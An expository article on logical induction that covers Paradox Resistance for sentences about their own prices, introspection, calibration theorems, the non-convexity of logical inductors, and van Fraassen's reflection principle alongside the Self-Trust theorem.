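The sequence consists of the first sentence's price on day 1, the second sentence's price on day 2, and so on, rather than one sentence's price over time. The price of χ₁₀₀ tends to 1 or 0 on later days, because anyone who has the day-100 price can check whether it was below p, and the deductive process eventually outputs the answer.

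#### The buyer and the seller

Suppose the theorem fails because the prices are too low. Then for some ε > 0, Pₙ(χₙ) is below p − ε on infinitely many days. Consider a trader who, on day n, buys one share of χₙ if the price is p − ε or less and none if it is p − ε/2 or more. Between those prices, the amount bought falls continuously from one share to zero as the price rises.

This trader buys only at prices below p, so every sentence it buys is true. It pays less than p − ε/2 for a share that will be worth $1, so it profits by more than 1 − p on each share.

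The trader also has to limit its risk, because a true sentence may be worthless in some plausible worlds until the deductive process settles it. It scales down its purchases so that it never holds more than one unsettled share in total, which keeps at most $1 at risk. Checking whether an old sentence is settled may take longer than the trader has, so on day n it spends n steps on each check and treats a share as unsettled until a check succeeds. Every share is eventually settled, because χₙ is about the output of a finite computation, after which the trader can buy again. The price is too low on infinitely many days, so the trader's total purchases and profit grow without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor.

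If the prices are instead above p + ε on infinitely many days, a trader can profit by selling one share at p + ε or above and none at p + ε/2 or below. Every sentence it sells is false, so it never has to pay out and keeps more than p on each share. Therefore, for any ε > 0, the prices differ from p by more than ε on only finitely many days, which proves the theorem.

#### The shorter proof

Garrabrant and colleagues use a budgeted buyer like this one in the proof of a related theorem. Their proof of Paradox Resistance is shorter and does not describe the traders. For the low prices, it considers the product

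rₙ × (1 − χₙ),

where χₙ stands for 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The factor rₙ is a ramp that is 0 if the price is p or more, and 1 if the price is at least 1/n below p. If the price is below p, the sentence is true and the second factor is 0. Otherwise the first factor is 0. The product is therefore zero in every consistent world.

An earlier theorem in the same paper, Affine Provability Induction, implies that the product still tends to zero when the price Pₙ(χₙ) replaces the truth value. But on any late enough day with a price below p − ε, rₙ is 1 and 1 − Pₙ(χₙ) is more than 1 − p, so the product is also more than 1 − p. There can therefore be only finitely many such days. The argument for high prices is similar, but uses the product of χₙ and a ramp above p.

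This argument proves a stronger result than the theorem. It also works for days when the price is more than 1/n below p, because rₙ is 1 on those days too. So from some day on, the price must lie within 1/n of p. The same is true of any other margin that a polynomial-time program can compute, however quickly it shrinks. But the argument doesn't determine the day on which this begins.

### Why the price does not settle at exactly 80 cents

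The price cannot be exactly 80 cents every day, even though it would then converge to 80 cents, as the theorem requires. Every one of the sentences would be false, so a trader who sold one share a day would earn 80 cents each time. A logical inductor does not allow a trader to make unlimited profit like this.

A continuous trader that sells at 80 cents must also sell at prices slightly below that. Suppose one trader sells one share at 80 cents or more, and gradually less as the price falls, reaching zero at 79 cents. Another buys one share at 78 cents or less, and gradually less as the price rises, reaching zero at 80 cents. If these are the only traders and they have equal weight, the firm's order depends on the price as follows.

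| Price | Buyer buys | Seller sells | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | nothing | 1 share | pushes it down |
| 79⅓ cents | ⅓ share | ⅓ share | none |
| 79 cents | ½ share | nothing | pushes it up |

The orders cancel at 79⅓ cents, so this is the price the algorithm looks for. At this price the sentence is true. The seller receives about 26 cents for its third of a share and pays out about 33 cents, so it loses about 7 cents. The buyer gains the same amount, and the firm as a whole breaks even.

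If this goes on, the seller approaches the limit of its budget and its orders shrink, so the balance moves up towards 80 cents. If the seller drops out, leaving only the buyer, the price can settle anywhere from 80 cents upwards. The sentences are false at those prices, so other sellers on the list can profit. Some of these have steeper ramps and trade only when the price is very close to 80 cents. As more traders join, the price has less room to move without giving one of them a steady profit.

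A buyer who pays almost 80 cents gains about 20 cents if the sentence is true and loses about 80 cents if it is false, so the bet is fair only if the sentence is true about 80% of the time. As with the scanner, nobody can tell in advance whether the price will be below 80 cents, but to the traders this looks 80% likely.

### What a logical inductor knows about its own prices

Most claims about a logical inductor's prices, such as "the price of Goldbach's conjecture today is between 90 and 99 cents", are not paradoxical. The Introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that a logical inductor learns to price such claims correctly on the same day, except when the price in question is near an end of the interval.

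Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, and for each day an interval from aₙ to bₙ whose ends a trader could compute from the prices. Choose any efficiently computable positive margins δₙ that shrink to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
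- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval by at least δₙ, the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is below εₙ.

The theorem does not cover prices less than this margin from either end. If the upper end is 80 cents and the margin is one cent, it covers prices of 75 and 85 cents but not 79.5 cents.

Without this gap, the theorem would contradict itself on below-p sentences. Let φₙ be the below-80-cents sentence χₙ, and let the interval run from 0 to 0.8. The claim "0 < Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8" is then equivalent to χₙ, except on days when the price is exactly 0, and Paradox Resistance implies that there are only finitely many of those. Suppose the price of χₙ is 79 cents late in the sequence. If introspection were perfect, the claim that the price is below 80 cents would have a price near $1, and so would χₙ, since the two are equivalent. This contradicts the price of 79 cents. If the price is instead 80 cents or more,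 perfect introspection would require it to be near 0, which is also a contradiction.

The only consistent price for χₙ is in the band around 80 cents where the theorem guarantees nothing. The price moves into this band and stays there as the band shrinks. The claim "the price of χₙ is below 80 cents" is also priced at about 80 cents, so the inductor is far from certain that the claim is true or that it is false.

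The algorithm remains uncertain even though it has just computed the price and could instantly compare it with 80 cents, because the comparison comes too late to affect that day's prices. If the algorithm then moved the price to $1 or $0, the sentence would be about the new price, and the comparison would be out of date. On later days the inductor can use the result, and the price of the earlier day's sentence approaches $1 or $0.

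### Long runs, slow convergence and running time

Paradox Resistance does not determine the price of any particular sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. A market could therefore price the first million below-80-cents sentences at 10 cents each and still meet the criterion. Those sentences would all be true, and traders could make a lot of money from them, but only a finite amount.

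The construction does put a limit on how much a given trader can win, but the limit is enormous. The firm never gets $1 ahead, and its other members never lose more than $2 between them, so trader number k with a budget of b dollars can gain at most

3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars.

If the buyer that corrects low prices is number 100 on the list and has a budget of $1, it could win up to about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars before the guarantee had any effect. Each share earns a profit of at least 20 cents, so it could buy nearly 4 × 10³¹ underpriced shares. A better-designed list would put useful traders nearer the top, but the proof doesn't depend on the order.

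For sentences in general, no logical inductor can have a computable rate of convergence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable. We would search for a proof and, in parallel, try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a later day than the computed one on which the price is outside the margin. If the sentence is provable, the first search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price tends to a limit below $1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. But no program can decide provability in a theory like Peano arithmetic, so no program can compute these days for every sentence and margin.

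This result covers all provable sentences together, so it doesn't rule out a better bound for below-p sentences alone. Garrabrant and colleagues left the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open question.

The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. Testing one list of prices for 100 sentences by brute force means checking 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of truth values, and the algorithm may have to test a huge number of lists each day. A Python version exists, mainly useful for seeing how the parts fit together. Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical inductors to Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can run but which has influenced practical methods. They add in their 2017 paper that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The proofs establish that the prices will eventually be good, but they give little insight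 into why a particular price moved on a particular day.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems in Lean 4, a proof assistant. The usual proofs rely on the same kind of self-referential sentence as Paradox Resistance, but the paper is about provability rather than markets.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies bounded traders to language models. It takes a finite set of claims with known logical relations, treats a model's credences as prices, and measures the largest profit a trader could guarantee by trading at most one share in total. For example, if a model gives 60% to a claim and 50% to its negation, a trader can sell half a share of each for 55 cents and must pay out exactly 50 cents, which guarantees a profit of 5 cents. The paper also limits the traders to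 certain classes, much as logical induction does. Its measure applies to a single set of credences, whereas the logical induction criterion only constrains an infinite sequence of them.

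## How often below-p sentences turn out true, and whether the prices are calibrated

Suppose a logical inductor prices a new below-80-cents sentence each day, and someone records that day's price and whether the sentence turned out true. The prices converge to 80 cents, so good calibration requires about 80% of the sentences to be true. Paradox Resistance doesn't guarantee this, because the prices could converge to 80 cents while always staying slightly below it, which would make every sentence true.

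That extreme case can't happen, because a trader who bought steadily would then make unlimited money. We need the general calibration theorems that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for logical inductors to find out how close to 80% the record must come.

### Measuring bias

Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a polynomial-time program can write down, and suppose the axioms prove or refute each of them. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. A test gives each day i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the bias it finds over the first n days is

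biasₙ = [w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ).

A negative bias means the prices were too low on average. Each day's weight may depend on the prices up to and including that day's, but only through the continuous formulas that traders use for their orders. The weights must also add up to infinity over all days, so that the test never runs out of data.

The Recurring Unbiasedness theorem states that, for every such test, biasₙ comes within any given positive distance of 0 on infinitely many days. So if biasₙ converges, it converges to 0.

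The simplest test gives every day a weight of 1. For the below-80-cents sentences, biasₙ is then their average price minus the share that are true. The average price tends to 0.8, so the share of true sentences must come arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. Infinitely many of the sentences are therefore true and infinitely many are false, since otherwise the share would tend to 0 or 1.

The Recurring Calibration theorem is closer to the everyday idea of calibration, because it looks only at prices within a band from a to b. Let vᵢ be the weight of day i's price in a window over this band, with sloping sides of some small width δᵢ. If these weights add up to infinity, the weighted share of true sentences,

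(v₁t₁ + … + vₙtₙ) ÷ (v₁ + … + vₙ),

comes arbitrarily close to some fixed number between a and b infinitely often, and if it converges, its limit is between a and b. This follows from Recurring Unbiasedness with vᵢ as the weights. Only prices inside the band count, so their weighted average is also inside the band, and infinitely often the share of true sentences almost equals that average.

For below-80-cents sentences, we can choose a band from 0.79 to 0.81. From some day on, every price is well inside the band, so every day has a weight of 1 and the share of true sentences keeps returning to the range from 79% to 81%. The same argument works for any narrower band around 0.80, so this theorem also leads to 80%.

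### Why the record may never settle

Both theorems allow the share of true sentences to leave 80% again after each return. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why with a sequence they call "clusters". Its sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block repeats a single claim, that a particular digit of π is even. The digits are so far out that the position of the fourth block's digit is a number too long to write down.

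A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%, but these forecasts will look badly calibrated most of the time. Whenever a block ends, it contains about 90% of all the sentences so far. If a block of a billion sentences is true, the share of true sentences is above 90% when the block ends. If the next ten billion are false, the share falls below 10%. The forecasts look calibrated only on the rare occasions when the share crosses 50%.

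One possible fix is to check conditional probabilities, since anyone who learns that the first sentence of a block is true can be sure of the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that we usually want the plain probability of a sentence. Calculating it from conditional probabilities would mean combining 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible histories of the first n − 1 sentences, and a small error in each could add up to a useless answer.

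A logical inductor assigns these sentences probabilities close to 50% if the digits are unpredictable. The theorem that shows this uses only tests with a fixed limit on the total weight between any day n and some much later day f(n), so no single block can dominate a test. The probabilities can therefore be as good as possible even when the plain record of how often the sentences turn out true looks badly calibrated.

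#### What a trader can do about a lasting bias

The proof of Recurring Unbiasedness shows the limits of its guarantee. Suppose that from day 100 on, the average price to date is always more than 10 cents too low. A trader can skip the first 100 days and then buy 1/2,000 of a share on each of the next 2,000 days, for one share in total. Buying a full share on each of the 2,100 days would have gained more than $210. At most $100 of that can come from the first 100 days, so more than $110 comes from the other 2,000. The trader bought 1/2,000 as much on those days, so it gains more than 5.5 cents.

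More investments of this kind start on later days, each with a guaranteed return. A trader could put money into one, wait for it to pay out and move on to the next, so a logical inductor can't keep offering them.

However, this argument works only if the bias lasts. The trader must stop buying after one share to limit its risk while the sentences are unsettled. If the bias swings back and forth, the trader may have bought mostly when prices were too high. The proof therefore shows only that the average price can't stay too low or too high forever. If it is sometimes too low and sometimes too high, the bias must pass close to 0 in between, because each new day changes the average less as the number of days grows.

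The share of below-80-cents sentences that are true could swing like this because traders find out late whether each one is true. Suppose computing the price on day n takes 2ⁿ steps. On day 1,000, a trader limited to 1,000³ steps can check only the first 30 or so sentences. If the market then prices hundreds of sentences in a row just below 80 cents, this trader can't learn from the results until much later. Recurring Unbiasedness doesn't rule out such swings, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't prove that they happen.

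### Days that are far enough apart

The guarantee is stronger if each sentence's result is available before the next sentence comes up. The Unbiasedness From Feedback theorem applies to a list of days d₁, d₂, d₃, … on which the truth of each day's sentence can be worked out in a number of steps roughly equal to the number of the next day on the list. The list itself must also be reasonably easy to compute. For every test that puts weight only on days on the list,

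biasₙ → 0 as n → ∞.

We know whether a below-80-cents sentence is true once we have computed that day's price and compared it with 0.80. If the price on day n takes 2ⁿ steps to compute, the list could begin with day 10, followed by day 1,024 (2¹⁰) and then day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Every logical inductor has such lists. Each new day can be the number of steps it took to compute the price for the previous day on the list, or a later day if that number is too small.

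On the days in such a list, the prices converge to 80 cents and the bias converges to zero, so the share of true sentences converges to 80%. This is ordinary calibration. But the gaps between listed days grow so quickly that the list contains a vanishing share of all days, so calibration on the list doesn't imply calibration on the other days.

The proof uses a trader that reinvests its winnings. It starts with $1, and on each day on the list it buys shares in proportion to its current wealth, such as a tenth of a share per dollar. It sells them on the next day on the list, when their price is already close to $1 or $0 because the result can be computed by then. Its stakes shrink when it loses, so it never loses more than its original dollar, and its wealth multiplies when it wins. If the average price over the first 1,000 days on the list is more than 30 cents too low, the trader's wealth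 is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times a constant that allows for the early days, when the prices of sentences with known results may still be wrong. If the average bias were that large on infinitely many days, the trader's wealth would have no upper limit, even if the prices were too high in between. A similar trader that sells first and buys back later covers the case where prices are too high.

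#### How long the long run is

None of these theorems gives a day by which the record should look balanced. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, about 95% of runs of 1,000 tosses will have between 77.5% and 82.5% heads. There is no comparable range for a logical inductor's first 1,000 below-80-cents sentences. If only 300 of them were true, that would not contradict any of the theorems.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* objects that when probabilities are only limit computable, "a miss here is as good as a mile", because there is no known rate at which the approximations improve. Statisticians also rely on results about very large samples, but they usually know how quickly their estimates improve.

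The paper's impossibility theorem applies to a logical inductor's limiting prices, since these give every theorem probability 1 and obey the usual rule for adding probabilities. No program can compute all of these prices to a chosen accuracy. Nor can a program produce bounds that converge to each price from below, because subtracting the lower bound for a sentence's negation from 1 gives an upper bound for the sentence, and the program could then use both bounds to compute the sentence's probability.

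This doesn't affect the calibration theorems, which concern the price on the day and not its limit. For a below-80-cents sentence, the limit is 0 or 1, and one finite computation can determine which. The objection about unknown rates does apply to the calibration theorems, though, and it is serious for anyone who wants to use a particular price. The paper ends with a search for a computable probability function that learns logic without knowing every theorem. A logical inductor's daily prices are a candidate, since they are computable and become coherent only in the limit.

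### Ten days under a sharp test

Suppose that on ten late days the price of the day's below-80-cents sentence is 0.7999 eight times and 0.8001 twice. The eight sentences with the lower price are true and the other two are false, so exactly 80% are true. The table shows the results of four tests. The gradual test's weight falls linearly from 1 at a price of 0.79 to 0 at 0.81, so it is 0.505 at 0.7999 and 0.495 at 0.8001.

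| Test | Average price | Share true | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten days equally | 0.7999 | 0.800 | −0.0001 |
| Gradual test | 0.7999 | 0.803 | −0.003 |
| Only prices below 0.80 | 0.7999 | 1 | −0.200 |
| Only prices of 0.80 or more | 0.8001 | 0 | +0.800 |

The first two tests are continuous and show almost no bias. The other two have sharp cutoffs. The one that counts only prices below 0.80 selects only true sentences, so it shows a bias of about 0.2 however long the record is. Recurring Unbiasedness would therefore be false if it covered tests with sharp cutoffs.

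One way a trader could try to apply the sharp test is to put the comparison with 0.80 into its order, but the order must be a continuous formula, which can't jump at 0.80.

The other way is to compute the day's price in advance and, if it will be below $0.80, order one share at any price. This order is continuous because it doesn't depend on the price, but the trader can't work out in time whether to place it. No polynomial-time program can compute the price of each day's below-80-cents sentence on that day. If one could, a trader could use it to determine which sentences were true before trading. It would then exploit the market unless the true sentences' prices converged to $1 and the false sentences' prices to $0, which would contradict Paradox Resistance.

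A steeper ramp doesn't help for long either. A test whose weight falls from 1 at a price of 0.7999 to 0 at 0.8001 would separate the ten sentences above perfectly, but later prices will be too close to 0.80 for it to separate them.

Recurring Calibration doesn't fail for a band from 0.70 to 0.80, because the same closeness makes the total weight finite, so the theorem doesn't apply. The window gives weight only to days when the price is below 0.80. The sentence is true on all of those days, so the weighted share of true sentences is exactly 1, which is outside the band.

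Anyone who applies the sharp test to old records will find a bias of 0.2, but they can't profit from it because the shares are no longer on sale at 80 cents.

### A market with more computing time

Traders can't apply the sharp test partly because they lack the time to compute the price. A tester with more time can apply the test, so whether a market's prices count as unbiased depends on the tester's computing power. Scott Garrabrant's *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* makes this precise. It answers a question from the mathematician Sam Eisenstat by proving that a weighted average of two logical inductors with the same deductive process is not always a logical inductor, even when the weights are equal.

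Start with any logical inductor and call it the weaker market. For each day n, let φₙ be the below-p sentence with p = 1/2 that refers to this market's price, and let f(n) be the time it takes to compute that price. Then build a second market with the usual algorithm, but let its traders run for any time polynomial in f(n), rather than in n. Call this the stronger market. It is also a logical inductor, because its traders include all the polynomial-time ones. (This requires f(n) to be at least n, but one can always replace f by something larger.)

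By Paradox Resistance, the weaker market's price for φₙ tends to 50 cents. A trader in the stronger market has time to compute that price and compare it with 50 cents, so it can determine whether φₙ is true. If the stronger market's price did not converge to the truth, this trader would exploit it. On late days, the average of the two prices is therefore close to 75 cents when φₙ is true and 25 cents when it is false.

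| | Weaker market | Stronger market | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| φₙ is true | about 50 cents | about $1 | about 75 cents |
| φₙ is false | about 50 cents | about $0 | about 25 cents |

An average price of 75 cents shows that the sentence is true, so a trader in the averaged market doesn't need to compute anything difficult. It can buy one share if the price is 70 cents or more, sell one if it is 30 cents or less, and reduce its order gradually to zero as the price moves from either threshold to 50 cents. It waits until the sentence is settled before it trades again. Once the prices are close to their limits, each trade earns about 25 cents, so the trader exploits the averaged market, which is therefore not a logical inductor.

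The construction shows that both original markets can be calibrated by their own standards while their average is not. Nearly all the sentences that the averaged market prices near 75 cents are true, and an ordinary continuous test detects this. The weaker market's prices are unbiased only in the sense that no polynomial-time test can find a bias. A test that runs in time f(n) can pick out exactly the days when φₙ is true, and on those days the weaker market's prices are about 50 cents too low.

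Commenters on the post ask what happens if two markets' traders can see each other's prices, and whether an average of the limits of logical inductors' prices is also such a limit. The counterexample doesn't carry over to the limits, because both markets eventually price each φₙ at its truth value. One commenter points out that not every weighted average of limits can itself be a limit, since there are uncountably many possible weights but only countably many programs that could compute a logical inductor. The commenter leaves open whether averages with rational or computable weights are always limits.

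### Cheating and uninformative forecasts

Calibration within a band is easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster assigned a probability of 80% to each of 100 claims, and only 70 were true. They can improve their record by assigning 80% to another 50 claims that they know are true. Then 120 of the 150 claims are true, which is 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this kind of cheating as the reason calibration alone is a weak property.

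Recurring Unbiasedness makes such cheating much harder because the weights can depend on more than the price. If a polynomial-time program can recognise the claims that the forecaster is sure of, a test can count only those claims and show that their prices are 20 cents too low. If the forecaster kept cheating this way, the bias would not return to zero, so a logical inductor can't do it forever.

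The share of true sentences among the below-80-cents sentences keeps returning to 80%, both over the whole record and on any infinite set of days that a polynomial-time program can pick out, such as the even-numbered or prime-numbered days. A trader can't make a steady profit by buying these sentences on a simple schedule.

Unbiased prices can still be uninformative. A price of 80 cents for every below-80-cents sentence doesn't help anyone tell which of them are true. Someone who ignored the market and gave each sentence the probability mentioned in it would do about as well.

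A market with more computing time can price a weaker market's below-50-cents sentences better than the weaker market does. Its prices for them are close to $1 or $0, and almost always close to $1 for the true ones and $0 for the false ones. But the extra time doesn't help it with sentences about its own prices. It too ends up pricing its own below-80-cents sentences at about 80 cents.

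## "My later price for this sentence will be below one half": trust in one's later beliefs

A logical inductor gains computing time as the days pass. By day 2,000 it has settled questions that it could only guess at on day 1,000, so its later prices ought to be better than its earlier ones. Relying on later prices is difficult with the sentence λₙ. For each day n, λₙ is true exactly when its own price on a particular later day, such as day 2n, is below 50 cents. It is a below-p sentence with p = 1/2, but the inductor has to price it long before that later day.

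### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule, which he called Reflection, for how present credences should relate to future ones. If P₀ is your credence today and P₁ your credence tomorrow, then

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x.

On the supposition that you will be 70% confident of rain tomorrow, you should be 70% confident of it now.

The usual reason for trusting one's later beliefs is that they will reflect more evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a detective who may soon see evidence that Miss Scarlet was the murderer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a fingerprint test will come out positive and raise the detective's credence in her guilt to 90%, and a 70% chance that it will come out negative and lower it to 20%. Today's credence should then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. Conditional on tomorrow's credence being 90%, today's credence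 is also 90%, because tomorrow's credence will be 90% only if the test comes out positive.

Van Fraassen originally defended the reflection principle with a betting argument. If you would pay 60 cents today for a bet on A and are sure you will sell it for 40 cents tomorrow, you are willing to take a certain loss of 20 cents. *Reflections on Reflection* (1994) calls the principle counterintuitive and connects it to van Fraassen's view that saying how confident you are is a commitment rather than a description of yourself.

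In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on bets, because he thought they brought in an oversimplified theory of decisions. His new example was a weather forecaster who at 6pm announces a 50% chance of rain, although by his own manual any overnight data would bring the 8am forecast below 20%. The evening forecast is defective whether or not anyone bets on it. This example supports a weaker rule, the General Reflection Principle, which requires only that your present opinion lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to have.

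The original rule fails for λₙ at every later price x. If the later price is 70 cents, λₙ is false, so your credence given that price should be 0, not 0.7. If the later price is 30 cents, λₙ is true, so your credence should be 1. The weaker rule still holds as long as the later price may fall on either side of 50 cents, because a credence of 50% then lies within the range of possible later prices.

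The fingerprint argument assumes that the later credence has no effect on the facts. This is true of Miss Scarlet's guilt, which does not depend on what the detective will think tomorrow. The argument fails for λₙ because the later price of λₙ alone determines whether λₙ is true.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove four theorems about later beliefs. Let today be day n and the later day be m = f(n), where f(n) is always greater than n and can be computed in time polynomial in f(n) itself. For example, the later day can be n + 1, 2n or 2ⁿ.

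The inductor's prices on sentences also give an expected value for a quantity X between 0 and 1. On day n, the expected value Eₙ(X) is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". If the four prices on day 4 are $1, 80 cents, 40 cents and 20 cents, then E₄(X) is 0.6. X can be the output of a computation that has not been run yet, such as one of the inductor's own later prices.

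Below, a ≈ b means that the difference between a and b tends to zero as n grows, and a ≳ b means that any amount by which a falls short of b tends to zero. φₙ and Xₙ can be any sentences and quantities that a polynomial-time program can output.

The first theorem, Expected Future Expectations, is

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)).

Today's estimate of a quantity is about equal to today's estimate of what the later estimate will be. If Xₙ is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, this becomes the second theorem, No Expected Net Update:

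Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)).

A logical inductor that assigns a 30% chance to a later price of 90 cents and a 70% chance to a later price of 20 cents will price the sentence at about 41 cents today.

No Expected Net Update is a weak kind of trust. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who gives φ a probability of 50% and is sure that its later self will work out whether φ is true, then react insanely by giving φ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later probability is still 50%, so the property holds. For λₙ, this reversal would not require insanity, because a later price of $0 makes λₙ true and one of $1 makes it false.

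The third theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, rules this out by looking only at some of the possible later prices. Let wₘ be a weight between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with the prices up to day m. Then

Eₙ(Xₙ · wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) · wₘ).

If the weight is close to 1 when the later estimate is high and 0 otherwise, the theorem means that today's inductor expects the later estimate to be right on average in the cases where it will be high. For the insane reasoner, let the weight rise from 0 at a later price of 80 cents to 1 at 90 cents. Of its possible later prices, only $1 gets any weight, and φ is false at that price, so the left side is 0. The right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

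The fourth theorem is Self-Trust. Choose a threshold pₙ and a small width δₙ, and let rₘ be the ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as the later price Pₘ(φₙ) goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · rₘ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(rₘ).

Informally, dividing both sides by Eₙ(rₘ) shows that an inductor's current probability for a claim, conditional on its later probability being at least p, is about p or more. For example, an inductor that currently gives a claim a low probability will still give it about 95% or more conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, provided that it currently gives such a price a probability that is not close to zero.

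#### Why the theorems hold

The ramp gives the day-m price Pₘ(φₙ) no weight unless it is above pₙ, so the price times the weight is always at least pₙ times the weight. A logical inductor learns to recognise this on day m, because its beliefs about its current prices are accurate to within a small margin.

The last step uses the Preemptive Learning theorem to move the conclusion back to day n. The theorem implies that if an inductor's later prices for a sequence of sentences reliably reach some level, its prices on day n eventually reach that level too. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying early and selling once the price had risen. The proof of Self-Trust applies a version of this theorem for expected values.

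### Today's price for λₙ

Paradox Resistance covers sentences about their own price on the same day, so λₙ, which is about its price on a later day, has to be re-indexed first. If the later day is 2n, we can list one sentence for each day m. For even m, the sentence is λₙ with n = m/2, and for odd m, it is a sentence saying that its own price on day m is below 50 cents. Each sentence is then about its own price on the day it is listed under. For example, the sentence for day 10 is λ₅, which is about its price on day 10.

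Every sentence on the list is now about its own price on the day it is listed, and a program can write the list quickly. By Paradox Resistance, the prices on those days tend to 50 cents, so

P₂ₙ(λₙ) → 1/2 as n → ∞.

The same relabelling works for any strictly increasing f that meets the two conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues use it in their proofs to turn results about the current day into results about a later day.

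Preemptive Learning then implies that the price on day n, Pₙ(λₙ), also tends to 1/2. If it were below 45 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could repeatedly buy a share of λₙ on such a day and sell it on day 2n for almost 50 cents, making nearly 5 cents each time. If it were above 55 cents on infinitely many days, the trader could sell first and buy the share back later. Neither can happen in a logical inductor, and the same argument rules out any other gap from 50 cents.

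Today's inductor prices λₙ at about 50 cents, but its prices still reflect what the sentence means. The axioms refute "λₙ is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" for every n, so the price of this conjunction tends to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude in their 2017 paper that a version of Self-Trust with an exact threshold would be false, and that it would be undesirable even if it were possible. A reasoner who could condition on the exact later price would know whether λₙ was true, so it should not defer to a later self who priced λₙ at 50 cents.

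### Self-Trust in numbers

Suppose the threshold for λₙ is 49 cents and the ramp is 1 cent wide, so the weight rises from 0 at 49 cents to 1 at 50 cents. Suppose also that today's inductor gives equal probability to a later price of 49.99 cents, which makes λₙ true, and one of 50.01 cents, which makes it false. The weights are then 0.99 and 1. Only the first case adds to the left side of the inequality, because λₙ is false in the second, so the left side is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The right side is 0.49 × (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.488, so the inequality holds.

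If the later price is instead 49.5 or 50.5 cents, the weights are 0.5 and 1, and the inequality fails.

| Possible later prices | Weight on the later price | Left side | Right side | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.99 or 50.01 cents | Rises from 49 to 50 cents | 0.495 | 0.488 | Yes |
| 49.5 or 50.5 cents | Rises from 49 to 50 cents | 0.25 | 0.37 | No |
| 49.99 or 50.01 cents | Jumps from 0 to 1 at 50 cents | 0 | 0.25 | No |

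A logical inductor therefore can't go on expecting, day after day, that λₙ will end up half a cent to one side or the other of 50 cents. To see how close the later price has to be, let it be d cents below or above 50 with equal chance, where d is at most 1. The weights are 1 − d and 1, so the inequality becomes

0.5 × (1 − d) ≥ 0.49 × 0.5 × (2 − d),

which holds only if d is at most about 0.04. A ramp 1 cent wide thus forces the later price to within about a twenty-fifth of a cent. With a threshold of 49.9 cents and a ramp a tenth of a cent wide, the limit is about a hundred times smaller. The theorem applies to every such ramp, so the distance has to shrink to zero.

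A sharp cutoff at 50 cents fails however close the prices are, because it counts only the later prices that make λₙ false. The left side is therefore always 0, while the right side stays at 0.25 if the chance of the later price landing above the cutoff is one half. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the inductor's probability for the sentence as "very low" given a later price of exactly 50 cents, but "roughly 0.5" given a later price extremely close to 50 cents.

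Even with the continuous ramp, the informal reading sometimes fails. With a threshold of 95 cents, any later price that gets weight makes λₙ false, so the credence in λₙ, supposing such a price, should be 0 rather than 95%. The theorem still holds because today's inductor is almost certain that the later price will be nowhere near 95 cents, so both sides of the inequality are close to zero. When the inductor gives a supposed later price almost no chance, Self-Trust does not constrain what it believes on that supposition.

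### A probability function that describes itself

The idea that a reasoner can know its own credences to any precision short of perfect is older than logical induction. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a suitable language can contain its own probability function, even though Tarski's theorem prevents it from containing its own truth predicate. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

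Part of the motivation was that ordinary logic cannot fully express trust in one's own reasoning, which would naturally be stated as "if I ever prove φ, then φ is true". A consistent and sufficiently strong system cannot prove this statement even when φ is a contradiction, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Replacing proof with high probability leaves room for a small error.

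The 2013 construction is a single coherent probability function P, with no days and no market. Its language includes a symbol for P, and for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b it satisfies

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

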